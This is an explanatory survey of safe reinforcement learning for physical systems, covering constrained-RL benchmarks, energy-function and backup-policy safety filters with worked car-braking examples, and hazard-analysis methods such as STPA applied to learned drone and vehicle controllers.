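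Most researchers avoid the problem by training in simulation, where crashes cause no damage. Wagner and colleagues state that they assume training in simulation and do not address safe exploration. Another method is to learn from recorded runs. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses a public collection of datasets that includes both safe and unsafe runs.

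### Violations during and after training

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019. Its simulated robots move towards goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, and the environment reports reward and cost separately. *Safety Gymnasium* succeeded it in 2023 and added tasks with speed limits. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes the original aim as testing whether agents can learn the best policy without sacrificing safety during training. However, many comparisons concentrate on the final policy.

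Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (*CRAX*, 2026) rebuilt and extended such tasks on faster hardware. They trained seven cost-aware methods, and one that ignores cost, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They ran each setting ten times, for 500 million steps per run. They called a final policy safe if its average cost over 128 episodes was below 25.

| Method | How it handles cost | Settings where it ended safe | Settings where it had the highest reward among safe methods |
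|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOSauté | adds the remaining cost budget to the state | 25% | 1 |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| CRPO | alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |
| P3O | raises a penalty while the policy breaks the limit | 71% | 8 |
| PPOPID | multiplier with a damping controller | 79% | 1 |
| FOCOPS | restricts each update, much as CPO does | 83% | 6 |
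| PPOLag | Lagrange multiplier | 96% | 2 |

A fixed penalty (PPOCost) met the limit half the time, while an adjustable one (PPOLag) almost always did. This supports Geibel and Wysotzki's objection to choosing the penalty by hand, although PPOLag often lost a lot of reward.

Theoretical guarantees did not predict the ranking well. Wachi and colleagues list Sauté RL and CRPO, the methods used in two of the lower-ranked entries, as safe after convergence, but list no guarantee for PPO-Lagrangian, which came first. A guarantee that holds after convergence doesn't cover a neural network that has not converged, and 500 million steps were evidently not always enough. Settings also affected performance. Changing one parameter that limits the size of policy updates raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward on a pushing task from roughly 30 to about 81.

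A policy that meets the cost limit at the end of training may have exceeded it often during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far the average cost of four methods exceeded the limit over all of training at the easiest level. P3O, which won the most settings, had the highest excess on seven of the eight tasks. On the task that limits a humanoid robot's speed, its average excess was larger than the cost limit of 25 itself. PPOLag and PPOPID also exceeded the cost limit on that task during training, but all three methods met it at the end. On two navigation tasks, every method exceeded the limit noticeably because the agents first had to learn which behaviour was unsafe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* reports that filters that override dangerous actions can sharply reduce violations during training.

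The final results look much worse when the limit is zero. Wagner and colleagues trained their algorithm and ten others on difficult *Safety Gymnasium* tasks and counted the episodes without a violation. On a task where a car drives to a series of goals, PPO-Lagrangian completed 45 per cent of episodes without one, and their own method completed 66 per cent. CPO reached 82 per cent, but its average reward was negative. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding separate safeguards when such policies go into use. When they raised the limit from 0 to 15, the other methods used up the extra allowance on the easier tasks but gained little reward.

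Reward alone can make an unsafe method look like the better one. In *CAPSULE* (2026), a Lagrangian method violated the constraints most often on a one-legged hopping robot and earned more reward because it ignored them. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that two older methods earned higher returns on *Safety Gymnasium* tasks but never found a policy within the constraint limit.

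All these counts include only what the cost signal records. In the pushing task of *CRAX*, the robot incurs a cost for touching a hazard, but the block it pushes can pass through one without incurring any cost.

### The dangers that researchers model

In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 72 papers published between January 2017 and August 2022. They identified 178 risk factors, which are dangerous or undesirable features of the environment, and sorted them into 13 types. The largest type, with 36, was the hazard state, which they define as a state the agent should avoid but can survive. The death state was second, with 32. It ends the task in failure, so it corresponds most closely to Geibel and Wysotzki's error states. Random transitions accounted for 22, explicit constraints for 20 and costs for 16. The most common approach,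 used in 18 papers, was to limit risk or cost.

In 148 of the 178 cases, the danger was mainly to the agent itself. Only ten cases threatened people or other agents. In 127 cases, the harm was immediate, so the agent could easily connect it with the action that caused it.

The typical danger was also far from rare. For 112 factors, the bad outcome was certain once the agent took the wrong action. Only four had a probability between 1 and 10 per cent, and none had a lower one, although Villalobos-Arias and colleagues could not assign a frequency to 35. An agent can learn to avoid a fixed pit after falling into it a few times, but an accident that follows one action in ten thousand is much harder to learn about. The researchers found no experiment that clearly tested such a rare accident.

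## How do energy functions keep a system out of dangerous states?

With an energy function, a controller can check before taking an action whether it would keep the energy low, whereas a cost signal records a violation only after the agent has committed it. The method comes from control theory. Under certain assumptions, it can guarantee that a system that starts in a safe state never enters a forbidden one, even during training, which is a stronger guarantee than a limit on average cost provides.

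### A car and an obstacle

The user first specifies the acceptable states, called the safe set, with a function $\phi_0$ that is zero or negative in those states and positive in all others. To keep a car at least 1 m from an obstacle, the user can set $\phi_0=1-d$, where $d$ is the gap in metres.

This function alone is a poor guide to action. Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². With a gap of 5 m, $\phi_0$ is −4, so the car's position is still allowed. But the car needs 10 m to stop, so even with full braking it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The safe set therefore contains states from which no action can prevent a violation.

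Designers deal with such states by building a second function, the energy function $\phi$, also called a safety index. For the car it can be

$$\phi=1+\frac{v^2}{2\cdot 5}-d$$

where $v$ is the speed. This is the minimum gap plus the stopping distance, minus the gap the car has. At 5 m it gives $1+10-5=6$, a high energy for a state that $\phi_0$ accepts. At 12 m it gives −1, and the car can stop with a metre to spare.

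Full braking keeps $\phi$ from rising. The gap shrinks at the rate $v$, so if the car's acceleration is $a$, the energy changes at the rate

$$\dot\phi=\frac{v\,a}{5}+v=v\Big(1+\frac{a}{5}\Big)$$

This is zero at $a=-5$ and positive for any weaker braking. A car that reaches $\phi=0$ 11 m from the obstacle and then brakes fully travels another 10 m in two seconds and stops 1 m short of it.

### Filtering the agent's actions

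A reinforcement-learning agent can propose actions in the usual way while a filter checks each one. The filter predicts the next state $s'$ and permits the action if

$$\phi(s')\le\max\{\phi(s)-\eta,\ 0\}$$

where $\eta\ge0$ sets how fast the energy must fall. If $\phi$ is at or below zero, it must stay there. If it is above zero, it must fall by at least $\eta$ or reach zero. When a proposed action breaks the rule, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted action, usually the one with the smallest squared difference from the proposal.

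Suppose the car updates its controls every tenth of a second and the agent proposes to hold a speed of 10 m/s at a gap of 11.5 m. The energy is −0.5 now but would be +0.5 at the next update, so the filter rejects the proposal. The gentlest braking that keeps the energy from rising above zero is about 2.5 m/s², so the filter brakes at that rate. At the next update the energy is zero, and the filter has to brake fully.

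If every state has a permitted action, the rule makes the set of states with $\phi\le0$ *forward invariant*, meaning a system that starts in the set never leaves it. If $\eta$ is positive, the system also *converges in finite time*, so a system that starts outside the set enters it after a finite number of steps. For example, if $\phi$ starts at 6 and falls by at least 0.5 per step, the system enters the set within 12 steps.

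The car's energy function doesn't give finite-time convergence, because the brakes can at most hold $\phi$ steady. The designer could change this by assuming weaker brakes than the car has. Using 4 m/s² in the formula gives $\phi=1+v^2/8-d$, and full braking at 5 m/s² then lowers $\phi$ at a rate of $v/4$. This lets a car slightly outside the safe set get back in, but at 10 m/s the filter has to start braking at least 13.5 m away instead of 11 m.

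### Choosing an energy function

Control theorists call an energy function *feasible* if every state has a permitted action. The original $\phi_0$ is usually not feasible. For example, at a gap of 1 m and a speed of 10 m/s, $1-d$ rises at 10 m/s however hard the car brakes, because braking affects the gap only by first changing the speed.

Few systems have a stopping formula as simple as the car's. In 2014, Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka proposed a general recipe, which adds multiples of the rates of change of $\phi_0$:

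$$\phi=\phi_0+k_1\dot\phi_0+\dots+k_n\phi_0^{(n)}$$

The number of terms depends on how many steps separate the action from $\phi_0$. For collision avoidance, one rate of change is usually enough, and a common form is

$$\phi=\sigma+d_{\min}^n-d^n-k\dot d$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the minimum gap and $\sigma$ is a safety margin. The exponent $n$ sets the shape of the function, and $k$ sets the weight of the closing speed.

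With $n=1$ and no margin, the car's energy is $1-d+kv$. To keep the energy from rising, the car must decelerate at $v/k$ or more, so at a top speed of 10 m/s the weight $k$ must be at least 2. With $k=2$, the filter requires a gap of 21 m at 10 m/s, almost twice the 11 m the car needs. A larger $k$ is also feasible but requires a larger gap. The designer therefore wants the smallest $k$ that still leaves a permitted action in every state.

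Liu and Tomizuka proved that a permitted action always exists at the boundary if the control input has no limits and the coefficients meet certain conditions. Real brakes and motors have limits, so the parameters need a separate check.

### Barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and reachability

Several branches of control theory use functions of this kind. They differ mainly in the condition that the function must satisfy.

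| Method | Condition | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set algorithm | $\dot\phi\le-\eta$ | where $\phi\ge0$ |
| Control barrier function | $\dot\phi\le-\lambda\phi$ | throughout the safe region |
| Lyapunov function | $V=0$ at a rest point; elsewhere $V>0$ and $\dot V<0$ | in a region around the rest point |
| Reachability | $V(s)=\max\{\phi_0(s),\ \min_a V(s')\}$ | in every state |

Liu and Tomizuka's *safe set algorithm* does not intervene until the agent's energy reaches zero. A *control barrier function* also limits how fast the agent may approach that boundary. (Papers on barrier functions usually write $h=-\phi$, so that safe states have positive values.) With $\lambda=1$ per second, the car at 10 m/s must start slowing at a gap of 21 m, where $\phi=-10$ and a constant speed raises it by the permitted 10 per second. With $\lambda=10$, the car can wait until 12 m. Outside the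 safe region, a barrier function makes the energy decay exponentially toward zero but sets no deadline for reaching it, while the safe set algorithm's constant $\eta$ does.

A *Lyapunov function* $V$ was originally a tool for proving that a system settles at a rest point. Its value falls along every path towards that point, so the system can't leave a region where $V$ is below a fixed level. Safety doesn't require the system to settle, since a patrol robot can avoid every obstacle without coming to rest.

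*Reachability analysis* computes, for each state, the highest value $\phi_0$ will reach if the system acts as well as it can from then on. The states where this value is zero or less make up the largest region in which the system can stay safe. For the car, the best strategy is full braking, and the gap then shrinks to $d-v^2/10$ at its smallest. The reachability value is therefore $1+v^2/10-d$, which is the same as the energy function built from the stopping distance. That energy function therefore excludes no state from which the car could have stopped in time.

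Most systems need a numerical solution on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 100 points per dimension, the car's gap and speed need 10,000 points, while a system with ten state variables needs $10^{20}$. The hand-built forms don't need a grid, but they exclude some safe states.

### The implicit safe set algorithm

Safeguards based on these methods have usually needed explicit equations of motion. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) replaces the equations with a simulator. The filter needs only $\phi(s')$, which it can compute by simulating an action and evaluating $\phi$ at the resulting state $s'$.

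To find the nearest permitted action, the algorithm starts at the agent's proposed action and tests points in several random directions. It doubles the step in each direction until it reaches a permitted action, then repeatedly halves the interval between that action and the last forbidden one. It returns the closest permitted action it has found. If every direction fails, it searches finer and finer grids of actions until it finds a permitted one.

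Their first theorem states that the set where both $\phi_0$ and $\phi$ are at most zero is forward invariant. It applies to collision avoidance in two dimensions, with circular robots and obstacles, and assumes that:

- the dynamics are deterministic, and the time between control updates is negligible;
- speed, acceleration and turning rate have limits, and the robot can produce any combination of acceleration and turning rate within them;
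- no more than one obstacle is critical at a time, meaning that its energy is zero or higher;
- the parameters satisfy a design rule.

The rule is

$$\frac{n\,(\sigma+d_{\min}^n+k\,v_{\max})^{(n-1)/n}}{k}\le\frac{-a_{\min}}{v_{\max}}$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the top speed and $-a_{\min}$ is the strongest braking. With $n=1$, it reduces to $1/k\le5/10$ for the car, which again gives $k\ge2$.

Real controllers update at intervals, so an action that is safe at one instant may be unsafe by the next update. Zhao and colleagues show this with a simulated robot that moves towards an obstacle. $\phi$ jumped to a large positive value partway through the run when the filter treated time as continuous, but fell steadily below zero when the filter checked the predicted next state.

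A second theorem covers controllers of this kind and adds finite-time convergence. It requires sufficiently short update intervals, constant acceleration and turning rate between updates, and a margin $\sigma$ larger than the distance the robot can close in one interval. Only one obstacle may be near enough to become critical by the next update. The theorem also requires a positive $\eta$ and an extra routine that stops the robot from circling an obstacle at a constant distance, where the energy would stop falling. (One inequality in the published design rule lacks a division by $k$ that the proofs use.)

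Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on eight tasks in Safety Gym, with robots that moved to goals or pushed a box among hazards or pillars. They attached it to PPO, which ignores cost. The filtered agent had no violations on any task, including during training. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had violations even with a cost limit of zero. A safety layer that assumed costs change linearly with the action usually had about as many violations as PPO alone.

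The filtered agent earned on average 95 per cent of the reward of the three safe methods, with a standard deviation across tasks of 9 percentage points. It earned about 81 per cent of the other methods' average reward for pushing a box with one hazard on the field, and about 107 per cent for reaching goals with one pillar.

The filter had ideal predictions in these tests because it queried the same simulator that determined what happened to the robot. A simulator of a real robot would make errors. The listed settings also set $\eta$ to zero, so the guarantee of finite-time convergence doesn't apply to the main results. In a separate test with the anti-circling routine, the robot started in an unsafe state and returned to the safe set within 100 steps in all 20 trials.

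The choice of energy function mattered as much as the search. In one unsafe state, an energy function based only on distance permitted no actions. Adding the closing speed allowed some actions, and a larger $k$ allowed more. But on a task with four hazards, the robot's reward fell as $k$ rose, because it had to stay farther from the hazards.

The filter also worked on a four-legged robot with 12 control inputs and 80 state variables. It had no violations and earned more reward than any other method in the comparison. However, the theorem assumes that the robot can produce any acceleration and turning rate within its limits, which is more plausible for a wheeled robot than for one that must coordinate four legs. Each decision took almost half a second without parallel computing, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the simpler robot. Simulation took up nearly all the computing time,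 so a faster model would shorten each decision.

### Learning from experience instead of a simulator

An agent without a simulator can learn how its actions affect the energy. The safe set actor-critic, which Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, trains a neural network to estimate

$$\phi(s')-\max\{\phi(s)-\eta,\ 0\}$$

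for each state and action. The training is the same as Q-learning with a discount factor of zero, since only the next step matters. The agent then maximises reward while keeping this quantity at or below zero. A second network supplies a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state, so a violation in one state can't cancel out against good behaviour in another.

An energy function gives the agent more information than a cost signal of 0 or 1. If a car approaches an obstacle at a constant speed, its energy rises long before a crash, and the agent can learn from that rise.

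The zero-violation result applies to a policy that satisfies the energy constraint in all relevant states. It assumes deterministic dynamics, a safe starting state and an energy function that always leaves at least one permitted action. The designers set the parameters of that function with a rule from an earlier version of the implicit safe set algorithm. The policy can still cause violations during training. Ma and colleagues report that their trained policies had no violations in Safety Gym or in simulated driving tasks that used a real vehicle's controller.

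As with error states, the method works only if the state includes the relevant information, here the gap and the closing speed. If the agent can't measure the speed of nearby vehicles, Ma and colleagues consider any action based on its observations dangerous, and they exclude that case from their method.

Much of the same team also tried to learn the parameters. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, adjust the energy function to reduce the average amount by which the best available policy breaks the energy constraint:

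$$J(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max\big\{0,\ \phi(s')-\max\{\phi(s)-\eta,0\}\big\}\Big]$$

A feasible energy function has $J=0$. The algorithm updates the policy most often, the multipliers less often and the energy function least often, so that the faster-updating parts have time to adapt to the slower ones. The theorem guarantees convergence to a local optimum if states and actions are bounded, the networks are suitably smooth and the learning rates shrink at the right speeds.

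A local optimum may still have $J$ above zero. Even an estimate of zero doesn't prove that a permitted action exists in states outside the agent's data. The paper therefore uses numerical checks as well as the theorem to support its claim that the energy function is valid.

Feasibility alone can also favour excessive caution. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesize Efficient Safety Certificates for Learning-Based Safe Control using Magnitude Regularization*, add a penalty for high energy. Reward can't do this job directly, because the energy function enters the problem only through the constraint, and the expected return has no gradient with respect to it. Their penalty is

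$$a\,(\sigma+d_{\min})^n+b\,k$$

with positive weights $a$ and $b$. It pushes the parameters down while the rest of the training objective pushes them high enough to leave a permitted action.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on two simulated aircraft, one of which had to turn to avoid the other. A numerical solution gave the true set of unsafe states. Without the penalty, the joint learning method marked too many states as unsafe. With it, the marked region was smaller but still covered every unsafe state. A hand-designed function marked an even smaller region but missed some unsafe states. They acknowledge that the penalty leaves their algorithm without a theoretical convergence analysis.

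### Safety through a backup policy

Another approach uses a *backup policy* to define the safe region. This second policy is used only to bring the system to a small *base set*, where designers have proved that the system can remain safe. A state is recoverable if the backup policy would reach the base set from it within a fixed time without breaking any limit on the way. An action is permitted if it leaves the system in a recoverable state.

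For the car, the backup policy could be full braking, and the base set could be a standstill at least 1 m from the obstacle. With a two-second horizon, a car at 10 m/s can recover from any gap of 11 m or more. With a one-second horizon, the car must never exceed 5 m/s, even on an empty road. A backup policy that used only half the braking force would need a four-second horizon and a gap of 21 m. A poor backup policy therefore keeps the agent safe but makes it unnecessarily cautious.

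Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train the backup policy with reinforcement learning. Their method, PS2-RL, has two phases:

1. The backup policy learns to reach the base set. A run scores $\beta^N$ if it arrives safely after $N$ steps, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and zero if it fails. Safe arrival therefore matters most, and a faster arrival scores higher.
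2. The task policy learns with a filter as its last layer. The filter replaces each proposed action with the nearest permitted one, and the training signal passes through it, so the agent can learn to perform well within the limits.

The safety theorem guarantees that, under any task policy, even an untrained one, the system stays in the safe set and its actions stay within the limits of its motors. The theorem requires that the designers know the deterministic dynamics, that the action enters the equations of motion linearly, that the base set is forward invariant under its own controller, and that every run starts in a recoverable state. The filter must also enforce its constraints exactly. In practice it checks a finite number of points along the backup path, so safety between those points and between control updates depends on smooth dynamics and fast enough updates.

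The learned backup policy needs no separate proof of safety, because the filter predicts where the policy would lead from the current state. If the policy often fails, the recoverable region is smaller.

The main test used a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose state has ten dimensions. It had to fly a vertical loop of radius 1.5 m, centred 2 m above the ground, under a ceiling of 3 m. The top of the loop was half a metre above the ceiling, so the drone couldn't follow it exactly. Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 test episodes per trained policy.

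| Method | Safe episodes | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Soft actor-critic, high penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Soft actor-critic, Lagrangian | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Barrier-function filter | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m |

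Model predictive shielding, which also relies on a backup policy, and the barrier-function filter were as safe as PS2-RL, but PS2-RL kept the drone closer to its intended path. Its learned backup policy explains much of the difference. Near the ceiling, that policy could recover from 69.3 per cent of the states tested, compared with 35.5 per cent for the hand-designed one.

An ordinary agent with a high penalty for violations was also almost perfectly safe and never exceeded the ceiling by more than 4 mm. On this task, a guarantee made little difference to the number of violations. But the result with a low penalty shows again that an ordinary agent's safety depends heavily on choosing the right penalty.

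When Yun and colleagues removed the filter after training, no episode was safe, because the task policy had learned to rely on it. Training an ordinary policy first and adding the filter afterwards gave full safety, but tracking was 41 to 45 per cent worse.

PS2-RL does not use a grid over the state space, so its computation grows much more slowly with dimension than that of reachability analysis. The most computationally demanding part of predicting the backup path grows with the cube of the number of state variables. Adding two walls to the quadrotor task raised the number of inequalities in the filter from 110 to 312, but the time per decision rose only from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds, and the drone still had no violations.

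On a smaller task, keeping a simulated vehicle in its lane at 5 m/s, a learned backup policy with a longer horizon recovered 98.18 per cent of the largest possible safe region. No such comparison exists for the quadrotor, because a reachability grid would be impractical. Yun and colleagues have not tested the method on a physical robot, and they leave uncertain dynamics and constraints based on camera images for future work.

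### When the filter has no safe action to choose

A filter can't prevent a crash when a car starts 5 m from an obstacle at 10 m/s. The theorems exclude such cases by requiring a safe starting state or enough control to lower the energy. When those assumptions don't hold, designers need a fallback, such as choosing the action that raises the energy least, but this doesn't guarantee safety.

Several hazards together can also leave no permitted action, even when each would be manageable alone. For example, a car may have an obstacle ahead and a truck approaching quickly from behind. Braking hard avoids the obstacle and accelerating avoids the truck, but no single action does both. The implicit safe set algorithm's theorems assume that only one obstacle is critical at a time, so they don't cover this case. With a backup policy, a state counts as recoverable only if one predicted path satisfies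 all the constraints together, which may exclude a large part of a crowded environment.

An error in the model can cause the same problem from a state that looked safe. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², a filter designed for 5 m/s² still starts braking only when the gap is 11 m. The car is then moving at more than 6 m/s when it reaches the 1 m limit. The designers could base the energy function on the wet-road braking rate, but the car would then have to start braking at almost 18 m on dry roads too. Extending the implicit safe set algorithm to random dynamics would involve the same kind of trade-off, and Zhao and colleagues leave it to future work with robust control methods. Even with a perfect model, the filter protects the car only from the hazards that the user included in $\phi_0$.

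## Where do hazard definitions come from, and how much work do they take?

A hazard definition starts as someone's judgement about what could go wrong. Safety engineers make these judgements through hazard analysis, which they applied to missiles, aircraft and chemical plants long before anyone trained a controller with reinforcement learning. Most of their methods assume that people designed the system part by part and know what each part is for.

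### Four methods of hazard analysis

*Fault tree analysis* (FTA) starts from a known accident or hazard and works down to its causes. Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, 2015). The analyst joins causes with "and" and "or" until only basic events remain. Suppose the delivery robot hits a pedestrian if its brakes fail, or if its camera and its bumper sensor both miss the person. The smallest groups of events that can cause the accident are called minimal cut sets. This tree has two, the brake failure alone and the two sensor failures together.

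In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team works upwards from the components or steps of a process, listing the ways each can fail and the effects of each failure. They then usually score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. This method can rank a less severe failure above a more severe one. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, needless breathing coaching scored $5\times8\times10=400$, while overriding a failed dose check scored $9\times4\times10=360$.

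In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a team looks for deviations from the intended design by combining each important quantity with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For example, the team might combine "more" with the robot's speed and ask what happens if the robot enters a crowded pavement too fast.

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen without any broken part. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, list five steps:

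1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what issues commands and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would lead to a hazard in some context.
4. Work out loss scenarios that explain why those unsafe actions might occur.
5. Derive safety requirements.

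The third step uses four prompts, and Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, turns each into a type of requirement. For the robot's brakes they might give:

- Braking is missing when needed: the robot must brake when a pedestrian is within its stopping distance.
- Braking itself causes danger: the robot must not brake hard while a cyclist follows closely.
- Braking comes too early or too late: the robot must brake within 0.2 seconds of detecting a person.
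- Braking stops too soon or lasts too long: the robot must keep braking until it is stationary.

### Why a learned policy is hard to take apart

A conventional drone has separate modules for perception, path planning and motor control, so engineers can ask how each might fail. A learned policy is often a single neural network that turns sensor readings directly into commands. Senczyszyn and colleagues point out that it has no separate modules that an analyst could enter in a fault tree or failure table.

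Even a full list of failures would miss some hazards, because a system can be dangerous while every part works as intended. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, warn against confusing safety with reliability. They describe a spacecraft whose software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) apply the same distinction to learned components in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*. They sort hazardous outputs by whether the designers expected the output, given what they saw when they validated the model, and whether the output was accurate. For a reinforcement-learning agent, an accurate output is the action with the highest reward. These criteria give four modes, and in two of them the hazardous output is accurate.

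One example is an aircraft that has learned to avoid collisions by banking left, which earns full reward in many situations. If another aircraft suddenly appears head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right. The first aircraft banks left, the other pilot follows the rules and banks right, and the two may collide. An analyst who looked only for errors in the policy would find none, because banking left was optimal for the reward the designers wrote.

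Smith and colleagues suggest preventing the expected modes through training data and penalties, and relying more on monitors and fallbacks for the unexpected ones. But they assume engineers can define a safety threshold on the state of the whole system, and they don't claim their four modes are complete. They also repeat an awkward observation by Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki that people often turn to machine learning because they can't write a specification for the problem.

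STPA suits learned policies better because it starts from the behaviour of the whole system. But its third step still requires separate control actions to examine, and an analyst cannot check every action in every state when actions and states are continuous.

### From a crash to a formula

Senczyszyn and colleagues apply their version of STPA to a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They list four losses: death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone and failure of the mission. One of their three hazards is that the drone comes closer to an obstacle than a minimum separation, which could lead to any of the four. The matching constraint sets that separation at 0.25 m. To score test flights, they turn the constraint into a penalty:

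$$\text{penalty}=-5\times\frac{0.25-d}{0.25}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the obstacle in metres, measured by LiDAR, a laser range sensor. (Beyond 0.25 m the formula would give a bonus, so it presumably applies only inside that distance.)

Someone has to make a decision at each step of defining hazards. The list of losses includes both an undelivered package and a human death, but the constraint and the penalty treat them the same, so a drone that hits a branch receives the same score as one that hits a hiker.

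Measuring the distance $d$ to the tree from the sensor is also a choice. If the sensor sits in the middle of the drone, the rotors are closer to the tree than $d$.

Senczyszyn and colleagues take the 0.25 m threshold from the mission's operating requirements rather than deriving it. Those requirements also allow a speed of 15 m/s, at which the drone covers 0.25 m in about 17 milliseconds. A second constraint requires the system to detect when the drone violates the separation and prevent a collision. A drone flying straight at a tree at that speed would have almost no time to do so. A threshold that grew with speed, like the stopping distance in the car's energy function, would fit that constraint better.

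The factor of 5 and the form of the definition both affect how severity is counted. The researchers wrote the constraint as a penalty, but they could have used any of the other forms of hazard definition. One flight might spend five time steps 0.20 m from a tree, while another touches the tree for a single step.

| Hazard definition | Formula or rule | Five steps at 0.20 m | One step in contact |
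|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | the formula above, inside 0.25 m | −5 | −5 |
| Cost signal | 1 for each step inside 0.25 m | 5 | 1 |
| Error states | every state inside 0.25 m | error | error |
| Safe-set function | $\phi_0=0.25-d$, at most 0 | violated, highest value 0.05 | violated, highest value 0.25 |

The two flights are equally bad under the penalty and the error states, while the near miss is five times worse than the contact under the cost signal. All four are faithful to the sentence "keep at least 0.25 m from obstacles" because it doesn't specify how bad a violation is, so whoever writes the formula decides that, perhaps without noticing.

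### What RL-STPA found

Because nobody can tell from the drone's neural network why the drone acts as it does, RL-STPA replaces the diagram of the control structure with phases of the mission. The researchers trained one policy on the whole task for 20 million time steps, then divided the mission into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They used STPA's four prompts to define unsafe actions for obstacle avoidance, such as avoiding too late or not strongly enough, and disturbed the simulation to look for their causes.

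The published results cover obstacle avoidance. The drone started on one side of a tree and had to reach the other side.

| Wind speed | Success rate over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The success rate was 90 per cent when there was no wind and three trees instead of one. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength. They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with obstacles of the same size and wind up to 4.5 m/s.

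The evidence for that limit is weaker than it appears. With 20 successes in 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be almost 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and with one failure in 20 it could be almost 22 per cent. In the windless test with a single tree, the drone succeeded every time but still violated the minimum separation, which the researchers had defined as a hazard in their analysis. They counted a run as a success if the drone got past the tree, so they based the operating limit on a measure that leaves out this hazard.

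In response to the violations, the researchers added a penalty for coming too close and trained the drone further at each wind level, for 3 million time steps per level. They haven't reported how the retrained drone performed, so the study shows how an analysis can lead to a changed reward but not whether the change made the drone safer.

A full search would be much larger than this demonstration. The method's disturbances include seven with adjustable levels: sensor noise, blocked vision, sensor delay, motor lag, motor noise, wind and fog. Testing five levels of each would mean 78,125 combinations, or about 1.6 million runs per mission phase at 20 runs per combination. Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest concentrating on the most important regions, but they acknowledge that testing may miss rare cases and that the method can't guarantee finding every loss scenario. The search also can't find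 hazards that the simulator leaves out, whatever the wind or fog settings.

### Mistakes made during development

RL-STPA examines a policy after training. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, argue that analysts should also examine its development. Of the 31 papers they surveyed that applied STPA to systems with learned components, only two modelled the development process, and the other 29 covered only the system in operation.

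Their extension, DeepSTPA, includes the developers in the control structure, so choosing training scenarios or writing a reward function counts as a control action that can be unsafe. They tried it on an emergency braking system trained with a deep Q-network, a neural-network version of Q-learning. The first unsafe action on their list is "incomplete reward function design", where a developer neglects a secondary goal and the car later brakes wrongly. DeepSTPA also covers problems inside the network, such as a layer that discards too much of the image.

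Treating the hazard definition as a possible hazard is useful. But the entry gives the analyst only an instruction to check whether the reward is complete, and no help finding what is missing. Some of the resulting requirements are equally general, such as using experience replay (learning from stored past experience), which is already standard in a deep Q-network.

Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than STPA, but also more time-consuming, costly and difficult. These are their own qualitative ratings, and they don't report how many hours either method took.

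### Safety cases for learning systems

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It usually relies on engineers' predictions, made at design time, of how the system will behave. An agent that keeps learning after deployment can make those predictions false.

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, outline a safety case for a reinforcement learning system. The top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, rests on four others: the system is in a safe configuration; when it learns, it can change its behaviour without introducing new hazards; if it can't do that, it can move safely into a fail-safe state; and the fail-safe state is itself safe.

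The second claim is the hardest to support, because showing that learning has added no new hazard requires someone who can recognise one. Bragg and Habli propose monitoring for early warning signs, which engineers would have to choose. They also ask whose values should determine what counts as acceptable, and warn that strict limits on learning could reduce safety by preventing the agent from finding a safer action than its designers had in mind. They leave the evidence for the four claims out of scope, so nobody could yet use their outline to approve a system.

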